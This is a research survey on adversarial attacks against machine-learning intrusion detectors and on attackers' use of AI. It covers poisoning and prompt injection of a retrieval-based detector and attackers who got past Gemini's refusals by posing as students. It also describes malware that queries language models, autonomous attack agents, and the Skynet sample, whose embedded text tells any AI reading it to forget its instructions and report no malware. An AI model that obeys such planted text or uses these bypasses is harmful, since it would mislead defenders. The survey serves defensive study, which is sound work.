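| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
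| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The first detector, then a second check of equal quality | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |

Perfect detection makes almost no difference. A second check helps a great deal, but the figures are based on the assumption that its errors are independent of the first detector's. Two models trained on the same data will often misclassify the same flows.

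Blocking every flow that raises an alert would stop nearly all the attacks but also cut off 10,000 legitimate exchanges. That is worthwhile only if stopping an attack prevents more than about 1,000 times the harm that a wrongful block causes. Having people check the alerts instead, at five minutes each, would take more than 800 hours. A more sensible design would log every alert, run a slower check on the flagged flows and block only those that also fail that check. Because a false-alarm rate that is acceptable for logging can be far too high for blocking, the designer needs to know what an alert will trigger before setting the detector's threshold.

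Microsoft's guidance for some of its protective rules is similar. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft recommends that a company run each rule for 30 days in a mode that only records what the rule would have blocked, count the false alarms, and add exceptions before switching on blocking.

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) credits Axelsson with formalising this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy. Real figures can be worse than the example. In a four-year study by Yang and colleagues, which Prinos and Brush cite, security analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day, and only 0.01% came from true attacks, which works out at between two and 13 a day.

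### AMDS: matching the classifiers to the attack

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, present an intrusion detector that changes how it classifies traffic according to the kind of attack it suspects. Six models of different types, from a decision tree to a small neural network, classify each flow. AMDS then calculates how uncertain the combined prediction is (H), how much the six models disagree (D), and how far the flow's features lie from those of normal traffic (A). After rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1, it adds them up:

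suspicion = αH + βD + γA, where α + β + γ = 1

AMDS learns the three weights from examples of attacks. If A exceeds 0.5, it assumes a "distribution-shift" attack, which alters the general statistics of the traffic. Otherwise it assumes an attack that follows the model's gradient. It then recalculates the suspicion score with weights suited to that type of attack. For flows that still look suspicious, it gives more influence to whichever of the six models did best against such attacks in training.

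AMDS judges whether somebody has tampered with the flow and labels the type of traffic. Its mitigation is therefore a corrected label, and it does not block traffic or isolate a machine.

Olukola and Rahimi trained the models on 50,000 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with 77 features per flow. They tested the system on 2,000 unaltered flows and 500 flows for each of seven attacks. Five of the attacks calculate or estimate gradients. The other two are cruder. "Injection" adds random noise to every feature, and "morphing" shifts every feature by a small fixed amount. All seven alter the numbers that describe a flow rather than the traffic itself. They mainly compared the system with the same six models voting equally and with those models after adversarial training.

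| Test data | Equal voting | Adversarial training | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five gradient attacks, average accuracy | 92.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Injection | 54.5% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
| Morphing | 49.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% |
| All seven attacks | 80.9% | 80.3% | 84.8% |
| Unaltered flows | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |

Most of the improvement is against one attack, injection. AMDS did slightly worse than its rivals against gradient attacks, which had done little damage to the ordinary models. It also made two more errors per 100 unaltered flows than equal voting did, which would mean 20,000 extra errors on a network with a million flows.

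On this dataset, AMDS performed better than its separate parts. When Olukola and Rahimi removed any one component, overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to between 81.1% and 81.4%. That is barely better than equal voting, so the components seem to depend on one another. This is the best evidence in these studies that joining defences can achieve more than using them singly.

The benefit disappeared on a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, where AMDS was 52.7% accurate and equal voting 52.9%. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the attacks were in effect stronger there, because each flow has 190 features and small changes to every feature add up to a larger total change. When they halved the size of the changes, AMDS gained half a percentage point over equal voting.

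Olukola and Rahimi also tried two adaptive attacks with full knowledge of AMDS's design. Against the stronger one, AMDS remained 94.4% accurate and the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time. But the undefended models were 95.8% accurate against the same attack, and neither attack lowered the suspicion score. The attacks were probably too weak to reveal much about the defence. They acknowledge that testing two variants does not guarantee robustness. They also did not test AMDS on unfamiliar families of attack, which matters because it needs examples of attacks to set its weights.

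Some of the detection results are hard to reconcile. The suspicion score reached 0.943 for two standard gradient attacks, on a measure where 1 means a perfect ranking. Olukola and Rahimi set the threshold to allow 10% false alarms, and a detector that ranks this well must catch at least 43% of the attacks at that threshold. Yet the adaptive test results show AMDS flagging 2.4% and 1.8% of them. One possible reason is that AMDS passes a flow without calculating its suspicion score when the six models are confident and agree. A 10% false-alarm rate is also very high for practical use, since it would produce about 100,000 false alerts in a million flows.

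### Protecting a detector that looks up past attacks

Apurba and colleagues worked on a newer kind of detector that uses a language model. Software turns each traffic flow into a short description and retrieves the five most similar descriptions from a store of 2,000 labelled examples. The language model uses them to classify the new flow's traffic type. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model explain its decision by citing past cases. It also gives attackers a new target, because the store may take in material from outside sources.

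The system, called RAG-IDS, has three tiers. The first detects and classifies attacks. The second writes a report and matches the incident to ATT&CK. The third chooses a response from a fixed list. It blocks exploits and backdoors, slows down denial-of-service traffic, and only records and reports scans and worms. People can overrule its choices. The design covers the complete chain from detection to mitigation, but Apurba and colleagues tested only the first tier, so the response tier provides no evidence yet for combining the two.

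The study covers two attacks on the store. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds descriptions of real attacks labelled "benign", so that the model retrieves them and classifies similar attacks as harmless. In a prompt injection, the attacker adds an instruction to a stored description. The defence scores each retrieved description on whether it resembles the new flow, whether its label fits its content, and whether it contains something like an instruction. It moves suspicious descriptions down the ranking but keeps them in the store.

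The label check compares a description with the average for each traffic type. The description of an attack relabelled as benign is still closer to the attack average than to the benign one, and this mismatch with the label reveals the relabelling.

The researchers repeated their experiments three times on 499 flows from CIC-UNSW-NB15, a reprocessed version of UNSW-NB15. They measured success with macro F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, counts every traffic type equally, and has a maximum of 1. Without any attack, RAG-IDS scored 0.270, while an ordinary decision-tree method scored 0.678 on the same flows.

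| Poisoned descriptions added, relative to the store's size | No defence | With all three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

At poisoning rates of 5% and above, the system did no better with the defence than without it, and at the higher rates it did worse. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the defence moving suspicious descriptions down, which can push out useful ones. But they also report that the defended system "recovers" 57% of its clean performance at 30% poisoning, a headline figure that makes the result look better than it is, since the undefended system keeps 62% by the same calculation.

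Combining all three checks added almost nothing to the label check alone. In a single run at 10% poisoning, both setups scored 0.210, compared with 0.222 with no defence. The resemblance check changed nothing, and the instruction check, which was not designed to stop poisoning, had almost no effect on it.

Prompt injection succeeded 0.6% to 2.4% of the time when the model read the tampered description alongside four clean ones. When the model read only the tampered description, the rate rose to 35% to 55%, and the defence could not help because there was no clean description to rank higher. Most of the protection therefore came from consulting several sources. For three of the five instructions tested, the defence lowered the system's overall score even when clean descriptions were available.

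Apurba and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, and they expect that an attacker who writes descriptions close to the benign average may get past the label check. They also drew the store and the test flows from the same dataset, so the results do not show how the system would handle unfamiliar traffic. They present the system as a companion to a conventional detector, which would filter the traffic first. Speed is another reason to filter first, because at 1.9 seconds per flow, one copy of the system would need about 22 days to examine a million flows.

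### When one component fails

Critics of unified design point out that a component shared by every defence can make them all fail. AMDS uses the anomaly measure A to choose both its detection weights and the models it relies on, so an attacker who pushes A across the 0.5 threshold may disrupt both at once. In RAG-IDS, the label check provides nearly all the protection against poisoning. Magika was a similar weak point in Gmail. Separate tools can fail too, but an attacker has to get past each one.

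Automatic response adds a risk because it lets an attacker influence what the defence does next. The weights in AMDS stay fixed once it is in use. Olukola and Rahimi suggest letting the system adjust them as attacks change, but warn that it would then have to tell real changes from traffic designed to mislead it. Every response would then be a possible route for poisoning. A system that blocks users or machines automatically carries a similar risk, since an attacker who can set off false alarms can get legitimate users cut off.

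Designers can still combine detection and mitigation, sharing information between tools without letting one tool decide everything and leaving drastic responses to people. But the more a framework depends on a shared component, the more important it is to test that component against attackers who know about it. Adversarial-input detectors have done poorly in such tests.

### When the product responds by itself

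Testing on stored datasets also means assuming that nothing else on the network reacts to the attack. Prinos and Brush show that this can be far from true in their study of endpoint detection and response products, which monitor individual computers and can block suspicious activity. In their closed-loop setup, an AI agent chose protective settings for Microsoft Defender XDR, an automated attacker called NodeZero attacked a network of eight machines, and the agent used the results to choose new settings. They ran the loop with two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, in four paired trials over nine days.

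Defender also has its own automation, which Microsoft controls, and customers cannot see how it makes decisions. Across the trials, the blocking rules that the agents switched on accounted for 51 of 4,758 blocks, about 1%. Microsoft's automation made the rest. In one trial, the Cisco model enabled no protections, yet Defender recorded 926 blocks. In the paired trial, Claude enabled three protections and Defender recorded 42 blocks. Judging the agents by the number of blocks would therefore have favored the Cisco model.

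The automation also changed during the study. It blocked 111 actions in a first test on 18 May 2026 and 991 two days later, on the same network with the same settings. This may be partly because old alerts made Defender treat the machines as high-risk, and the researchers eventually began clearing alerts between trials. If they had introduced a new defence between those two tests, they could have wrongly credited it with a ninefold improvement.

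The logs did not reliably show how many attacks Defender stopped. Defender reports some events only once an hour for each process, so its count can be too low. The count can also be too high, since one rule against password theft fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows activity.

This study tested one product on one small network, and Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero. Nobody tried to deceive a learned model, so the results don't measure resistance to adversarial machine learning. They still help in judging a unified framework, because many companies already own a product that joins detection to an automatic response. That response can be narrow. In these tests, Defender restricted essentially one user account, the one NodeZero used to get in, and did not restrict the other accounts NodeZero used.

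Researchers could switch the automation off to isolate the effect of a new defence, but Microsoft leaves it fully on by default, so the result might not apply to most customers. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the new defence's contribution alongside that of the vendor's automation, and then removing one component at a time to see what each adds.

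## Whether laboratory attacks work on real network traffic

The attacks used to test AMDS changed the numbers describing each flow, but nobody sent the altered flows across a network. Most research on evading intrusion detectors works this way. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) calls it a standard protocol but says that some altered numbers may not match any flow an attacker could produce. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML for Network Intrusion* (2026) keeps its changes within plausible limits but acknowledges the same limitation. Malware authors face a similar problem, but they control the whole file, while a network intruder controls only part of the exchange.

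### What an attacker can change in a flow

A flow of 10 packets that carries 5,000 bytes in total has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. Suppose an attack in feature space changes the mean to 900 so that the detector passes the flow, but leaves the packet count and total unchanged. Ten packets with a mean size of 900 bytes would total 9,000 bytes, not 5,000. The detector may well classify the altered values as harmless, but no real traffic could produce them.

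In a real flow of 10 packets, a mean packet size of 900 bytes requires a total of 9,000 bytes. If the flow still lasts two seconds, its rate also rises, from 2,500 to 4,500 bytes a second. A detector that uses the total or the rate may score the flow as more suspicious than before.

The attacker also sends only one side of the conversation. Suppose the attacker sends six of the 10 packets and the victim sends four in reply. The attacker cannot enlarge the replies, so the six packets must carry all 4,000 extra bytes, bringing each to about 1,167 bytes. Raising the mean for the whole flow to 1,200 bytes would require about 1,667 bytes in each of the six, more than the usual Ethernet limit of 1,500.

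Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort 13 common features by how much control an attacker has over them.

| Attacker's control | Features |
|---|---|
| Direct | Duration; packets sent; bytes sent |
| Indirect, through other features | Total packets; total bytes; packet rate overall and in each direction |
| None | Packets and bytes in the replies; protocol; the two port numbers |

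Even the last group can change in a live exchange. Servers usually acknowledge what they receive, so extra packets from the attacker may prompt extra replies and change numbers the attacker meant to leave alone.

Protocol rules further limit what an attacker can change. A flag is either 0 or 1, and many protocol numbers have no meaning. McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2022), in *Functionality-Preserving Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Classification in Cybersecurity and Intrusion Detection*, point out that a suitable firewall rejects malformed packets, so a badly altered one may never reach its target. Some changes are also possible in only one direction. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, limit their attack to enlarging or delaying packets, because shrinking a packet can disrupt the connection and nobody can forward a packet before it arrives.

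Traffic altered to evade detection also has to keep working as an attack. A denial-of-service flood that slows to the pace of ordinary browsing no longer overwhelms a server, and altering the text of an SQL injection will probably disable it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) cites an earlier survey which found that studies of these attacks had not properly evaluated whether the altered traffic remained malicious.

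Changes made to evade a detector can disappear before the traffic reaches a network. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) used an attack that turns 235 packets into an image, alters only the part that represents the time gaps between packets, and converts the image back. The altered images fooled the detector while they were in memory. To save them as packet recordings, the researchers had to round the gaps to whole microseconds and keep the timestamps in order. When they read the recordings back, the detector's scores had returned almost to their original, malicious values. Delays on a real network would also change the gaps.

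### Four studies of intrusion detectors

None of the four studies below, which date from 2022 to 2026, reports sending altered traffic across a network. *Adversarial attacks against supervised machine learning based network intrusion detection systems* (Alshahrani, Alghazzawi and colleagues, 2022) tested two detectors trained on labelled examples. elShehaby and Matrawy published their case against such attacks in 2023 and revised it in March 2026. Debicha and colleagues' attack on detectors for connected devices appeared that same month. elShehaby and Matrawy followed with *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* in May 2026.

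| Study | Dataset | What the attacker knows | Result without a defence | Result with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshahrani and colleagues | CICIDS2017 | The detector's dataset, but not the model | Accuracy falls from 99% to 94% and 96% | None tested |
| elShehaby and Matrawy | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Everything, but out of date once the detector retrains | Accuracy falls from over 99% to between 15% and 84% | 93% to 99.8% after retraining |
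| Debicha and colleagues | ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT | Common features and similar data, but not the model | Average detection falls from over 90% to between 49% and 64% | 60% to 74% |
| *A No-Defense Defense* | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, corrected version | Everything | Under 30% of attacks succeed against a small network | Over 50% succeed against larger networks with adversarial training |

The results are hard to compare because accuracy counts errors on harmless traffic as well as missed attacks.

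### Artificial traffic in the 2022 study

Alshahrani and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, the type of system behind MalGAN, to imitate the records in CICIDS2017. They added 50,000 of its artificial records to the test data for a decision tree and a logistic regression model. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, like the linear spam filter.

The fall in accuracy looks small because the test set already held about 850,000 ordinary records. The decision tree must have misclassified at least seven in ten of the artificial records for overall accuracy to drop from 99% to 94%. Because the detectors sorted traffic into seven classes, some of these errors may have been false alarms or one kind of attack mistaken for another, rather than attacks that got through. The generator also received no feedback from the detectors, and some of its records may not have resembled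 any real class of traffic. The study shows that unfamiliar records confuse these models, but it doesn't report how often attacks evaded them.

The same researchers tested poisoning by adding artificial records, most of them with scrambled labels, to a smaller training set, which left about a quarter of all the training labels wrong. The decision tree's accuracy on clean test data fell only from 98% to 97.8%, and logistic regression's fell from 98.8% to 98%. But most of the traffic was harmless, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare attacks. The F1 score is a better measure here, and logistic regression's fell from 61% to 50%.

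### The case that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy's main argument concerns access. An intrusion detector sends its alerts to security staff, so an outsider cannot see which traffic raised one, and the numbers that the model receives are even further out of reach. An intruder who could read the alerts would have no need of gradients and could simply try variations until one passed.

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed research from 2022 onwards and found three approaches that might work in practice, each with a drawback. An attacker can change packets blindly, but this sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect. An attacker can try to infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, but these also vary with the load on the network. An attacker can also train a substitute model, but the study they examined assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training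 data. Although their title uses the word "impractical", elShehaby and Matrawy still think that all three approaches could do serious damage.

Their experiment gave the attacker full knowledge of three detectors and direct control of the features. The detectors retrained each day on a mix of old and new traffic that contained no attacked examples. The attacker calculated gradients on the first day and kept using them. The table gives the share of malicious flows each detector still caught under projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the gradient in several steps.

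| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine (a linear model) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The attack with current gradients reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 58.4%, but the network still detected 92% of the malicious flows. elShehaby and Matrawy had altered the entire test set, including the harmless flows. Most of the errors were false alarms on those harmless flows, and false alarms do not help an intruder go unnoticed.

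Retraining helped the other two detectors much more, but the simple neural network still missed about one malicious flow in seven after two days. The linear model recovered so completely that the first retraining must have changed it a great deal. Three days of data from one test network are not enough to show whether routine updates would usually do the same.

The attacker in this experiment also never updated the gradients. Wu and colleagues let both sides retrain in a study of disguising blocked internet traffic from a censor. After four rounds, 43.5% of the disguised flows still passed as the permitted application the researchers had chosen. Retraining therefore protects less against an attacker who can also retrain. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to make little difference to blind changes, which do not depend on the model.

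### The black-box attack on connected devices

Debicha and colleagues gave the attacker no access to the detector and no feedback from it. They split each dataset in half and trained the defender's models on one half and the attacker's substitutes on the other. The attack changed only the three features under the attacker's direct control, moving them towards the average for harmless traffic until the substitute classified the flow as harmless. The researchers then tested the altered records on the defender's models.

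The share of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks caught by XGBoost, a common type of model, fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. For backdoor attacks, the share caught by each of the four types of model fell from more than 90% to less than 10%. The average change in a flow's duration was usually about a second or less.

These results are more realistic than those of the 2022 study because the attacks preserve the links between features. But the attacker's data came from the same recordings as the defender's, with the attacks already labelled. elShehaby and Matrawy criticised a similar assumption in Debicha's earlier substitute-model study. A real outsider would have to build a similar network and hope that its traffic resembled the target's. Debicha and colleagues describe how an attacker could produce the changes in real packets, but they don't report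 testing whether the altered attacks still worked.

Their defence places a filter in front of the intrusion detector. The filter contains 13 small models, one for each feature, and gives more weight to those that did best at recognising altered traffic. The better of two ways to combine the models' votes raised average detection by 10 to 19 percentage points, but the other lowered detection from 50% to 39% in one pairing of attacker and defender.

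The filter had trained on the same attack it was tested against, so the test was easy. Debicha and colleagues argue that the defence preserves performance on ordinary traffic because it leaves the detector unchanged. But a filter can still reject harmless flows before they reach the detector, and the results for the defence include only detection rates.

### A small network without a defence

In *A No-Defense Defense*, elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations to see whether a simpler model can do without adversarial training. Neural networks with more layers were usually easier to fool. Using more features generally made networks easier to fool too, although those with 12 features were sometimes easier to fool than those with 30.

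Their preferred design has one hidden layer and uses 30 features. It trained in about eight seconds and achieved an F1 score of 99.5% on unaltered traffic. When the attacker could make the largest changes, fewer than 30% of attacks succeeded against it. Attacks on deeper networks that used all 123 features and had undergone adversarial training succeeded from just over 50% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the design.

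The small network also had fewer layers and features, so this comparison does not show that adversarial training is useless. A fair test would apply adversarial training to the small network as well.

elShehaby and Matrawy say gradient masking accounts for part of the small network's resistance to attack. In gradient masking, the model's gradients provide little useful information about how to change the input. Masking does not necessarily remove the model's weak points, and an attacker might still find them by working on a different model and transferring the results, which the study did not test. The study's attacker could change features directly, even if the new values did not describe a possible flow. elShehaby and Matrawy intend this only as a worst case.

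### Where the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the attacker can do. The high success rates in elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments do not contradict their claim that evasion is impractical, because they gave the attacker access that they think outsiders lack. They disagree with Debicha and colleagues more narrowly, about how closely an outsider can reproduce the defender's data, which none of the four studies measured.

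An attack's success also depends on how much of the flow the attacker can see. An attacker altering a stored record has the complete flow, but one sending live traffic must commit to each packet before seeing the next. With the first 30 packets visible in advance, Wu and colleagues disguised their traffic successfully 82.0% of the time on one dataset and 81.8% on another. When they had to commit to each packet in turn, the rates fell to 33.2% and 5.6%. Their target was a censor's classifier, and they controlled a relay at the far end of the connection, so they could alter traffic in both directions. An intruder attacking someone else's server normally cannot do this and so has fewer ways to disguise the traffic. But the intruder only needs the traffic to look harmless, while Wu and colleagues had to imitate a specific application.

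Results for ToN-IoT are harder to reconcile. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, also assumed an attacker who never queries the detector. They changed only packet timing and recalculated every feature from the new times, though they did not send the packets either. Their attack hid DDoS traffic at most 0.01% of the time and backdoor traffic 17% to 23% of the time. Debicha and colleagues hid most of both using the same dataset.

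Debicha and colleagues could also change the number of packets and bytes, but their denial-of-service attacks mostly needed only a change in duration, so this extra freedom may not explain the whole gap. The two teams also used different features, and Ennaji and colleagues' detectors classified traffic in two-second windows instead of whole flows. Nobody has yet run Debicha and colleagues' attack on the original packets and recalculated the features. Doing so would show how much of the attack's success depends on editing records.

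The type of traffic can matter as much as the attack method. On a second dataset, Ennaji and colleagues' timing attack succeeded 85% to 96% of the time against DDoS traffic, which tied up connections slowly instead of flooding the network. Some of that success came from the attack emptying windows of packets, which left the detector with nothing to classify. An evasion rate for DDoS is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the traffic.

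Gradient attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 also cut the linear model's accuracy to 15% but left the ordinary models in the AMDS study at 92.5%. The models, features and permitted changes all differed, so the difference in accuracy is weak evidence of a real conflict.

### A test on live traffic

Wu and colleagues come closest to a realistic test. They checked that their altered flows obeyed the protocol, replayed them on a test network and let the defender retrain. But the traffic they disguised came from ordinary applications, so they could not check whether a disguised intrusion would still succeed.

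To settle the remaining questions, researchers would need an isolated network with working servers and an intrusion detector set to a false-alarm rate that security staff could tolerate. The attacking team would collect its own data on a separate network and see neither the detector's training data nor its alerts. It would launch three versions of each intrusion: one unaltered, one altered by the method under test, and one altered at random by a similar amount. The detector would calculate its features from the packets that arrived. An attempt would count as a success only if it raised no alert and still achieved its purpose on the target machine.

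The defender would then retrain on a normal schedule while the attackers updated their substitute model, and both teams would repeat the test on a second network. If the calculated changes did no better than random ones, elShehaby and Matrawy would be right that attackers have little reason to use them. If they did much better and kept doing so after retraining, the results of Debicha and colleagues would deserve more weight. By the same arithmetic as for random audits, if 300 independent attempts all failed, the defender could be 95% confident that the evasion rate on that network was below about 1%.

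## What attackers have been seen to do

News reports about AI attacks tend to mix three activities. People use AI to prepare attacks, for instance to write malware or phishing emails. Some malware and attack tools use AI during the attack, to write commands or choose the next step. And some attackers try to deceive a model that the defender relies on, which is the only one of the three that is adversarial machine learning in the strict sense. There is plenty of evidence that attackers use AI, but much less that they have deceived a defender's model, and most of that evidence shows only that they tried.

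The main public record is a series of reports from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers. The series includes *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, and the February, May, September and November 2026 editions. The group can see how attackers use Gemini, Google's language model, and it draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant investigators have handled.

### People using AI to prepare attacks

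The most direct evidence comes from the prompts attackers typed. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses records of prompts that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected from attackers' own machines. The attackers were using ordinary AI products such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini.

In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group also described attackers who got around Gemini's refusals by posing as students or as contestants in a hacking competition. While asking Gemini for help with a script, an Iranian state-backed group revealed the address of its control server and the script's encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

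By February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group could connect some prompts to later attacks. One group of attackers used Gemini to look for sensitive account credentials and email addresses, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to every account it had looked up. It's harder to say how much Gemini contributed, since attackers looked up email addresses before language models existed. Google had not yet seen state-backed groups gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

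Two security companies have counted cases of attackers using AI. Sophos (2026) reviewed 86 customer incidents from the year to June 2026 that its staff had tagged for AI involvement, and confirmed 34. It calls these "adversarial AI activity", meaning that an adversary used AI, not that anyone attacked a model. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks analysed 405 malware samples linked to AI and found only 12 of them on real computers.

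The 12 samples came from machines in three countries that ran Palo Alto's product, so the other samples may have reached computers the company does not protect. The count also does not fully support Kovacs's headline, because researchers would need the same figure for malware written without AI to show that AI has left malware's success rate unchanged.

Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team behind the study, reports that seven of the 12 samples were variants of one ransomware program, FunkSec. Several researchers think its makers used a language model to help write it. Unit 42's category also includes malware that only uses AI as bait, so some of the 12 samples may not involve AI in any other way. FunkSec switches off Windows Defender, and an attacker who can do that doesn't need to deceive it.

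### An exploit that AI probably helped to write

The strongest claim about AI-assisted preparation came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that well-known criminal groups had planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser, and it let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google told the maker, and the warning may have stopped the attack before it began.

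Google's analysts had the exploit itself, a short Python program, but they inferred with "high confidence" from its style that AI had played a role. The program contained a great many explanatory notes and a severity score that an AI model seemed to have made up, and it was laid out like a textbook example. They don't think the model was Gemini.

Those clues are good evidence that a language model wrote the program. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google points to the type of flaw as evidence that a model helped find it. The developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose. Automated tools that look for crashes tend to miss such mistakes, while language models are good at spotting them. The argument is plausible, but people find flaws of this kind too.

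### Decoy code

The same report describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain long stretches of code that play no part in the attack. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks 32 times whether the computer is set to daylight saving time. CANFAIL has comments marking certain blocks as unused, from which Google infers that the attacker had asked a language model for filler.

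The filler code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM closely resembles the ordinary words that spammers use to pad their messages. It is the closest example in these reports to the padding attacks that researchers have tested in laboratories. If the attackers added it to lower a learned detector's score, the two would belong in C3 of Schröer and colleagues' scheme, AI used against AI. But filler also hides malicious lines from human analysts and changes the patterns that signature scanners match. Google says the code was probably there to disguise the malware but does not say from what or whom, so it is unclear whether the two belong in C3.

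### Malware that calls a language model

Google's November 2025 report was its first to describe malware that sends requests to a language model while running. The table also includes two malware families from the editions that followed.

| Malware | What the model does | What Google had seen |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that gather documents and system details | Use against Ukraine by APT28, a Russian state-backed group |
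| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's computer for passwords and keys, using AI tools already installed there | Use in real operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Unfinished samples that could not compromise a device |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that find, steal and encrypt files | A proof of concept |
| HONESTCUE | Writes the code that fetches further malware | Samples, probably from one developer or a small group |
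| PROMPTSPY | Reads the layout of a phone's screen and decides where to tap | A working Android program, absent from Google's app store |

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. It is disguised as an image generator. While the user types requests for pictures, it queries an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, for Windows commands and runs the output without checking it. The commands are routine, and the attackers could have written them into the program themselves, so it isn't obvious what they gained by using a model.

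One possible gain is concealment, because commands that are not in the file can't match a signature. Google thinks this was the purpose of PROMPTFLUX. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour, but the programmer had disabled the rewriting function in the samples Google examined. HONESTCUE requests fresh code and runs it in memory, leaving nothing on the disk for a scanner to read. Google believes its maker wanted to defeat both static scanning and network monitoring.

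None of this requires deceiving a learned model. Google describes PROMPTFLUX as a way around signature-based detection, which virus writers have defeated with self-modifying code for decades. Rewritten code might also get past a learned detector, but Google reports no test of that. Malware that depends on an outside company's model stops working properly if the company closes the account, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX. PROMPTSPY's makers seem to have expected such closures, because they can send the malware new Gemini keys after it has infected a phone.

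*Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) reports a further case, discovered through a free toolkit for finding and classifying malware that uses AI. Talos released the toolkit that September (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*).

### From prompts to agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using other programs and deciding what to do next. In February 2026, Google had seen an advertisement for a tool and interest in agents among attackers, but no evidence that agents had been used in real attacks. In May, it described a suspected Chinese group that had used two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. Hexstrike kept an updated map of the target's systems and switched between scanning programs on its own. Strix looked for weaknesses and checked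 whether they were real.

The September report described a completed theft. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), attackers who were probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a set of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours, fixing their own technical problems and changing internet addresses without an operator. The six hours do not include the time people spent breaking in and writing the instructions.

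By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a move from simple prompting to groups of agents that work with little supervision, and its report's title included the words "Crosses a Significant Threshold". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) highlights one framework that attacked known flaws with no human input. Software makers had already released fixes for those flaws, so those at risk were users who had not installed them.

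*Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) describes such a framework, in which a person supplies a target and a goal, and a planning agent assigns tasks to other agents. These agents look for exposed files, try the login and password-reset pages, and search for ways into restricted data. If a security system blocks them, they switch to another internet address and try again.

Changing address is an old way to get around a block, and it doesn't involve deceiving a model. The agents make attacks faster and let one person run more of them, but they look for weaknesses that ordinary controls are supposed to close. Kidwai also notes that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, compared with about eight a month a year earlier. AI may well explain part of that rise, but the count alone can't show this because it includes flaws that people found without AI.

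### Text written for the defender's AI

Nearly all public cases of attackers trying to deceive a defender's model are prompt injections. Analysts now often extract the readable text from a suspicious file and give it to a language model to help work out what the file does. Some malware authors have begun to add text to their files that is meant to deceive that model.

Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, published the first such case in *In the Wild* (2025). In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal. The program contained a passage telling any AI system that read it to forget its earlier instructions, behave like a calculator and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the passage and continued analysing the code.

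Skynet had barely spread, if at all. Check Point describes a single sample that seemed half finished. It collected login keys and other data but printed them on the screen instead of sending them to anyone, and it prepared resources that it never used. Its author may have been a criminal testing an idea or somebody playing a joke. The failure against two models shows that this wording was poor. Check Point expected better attempts to follow.

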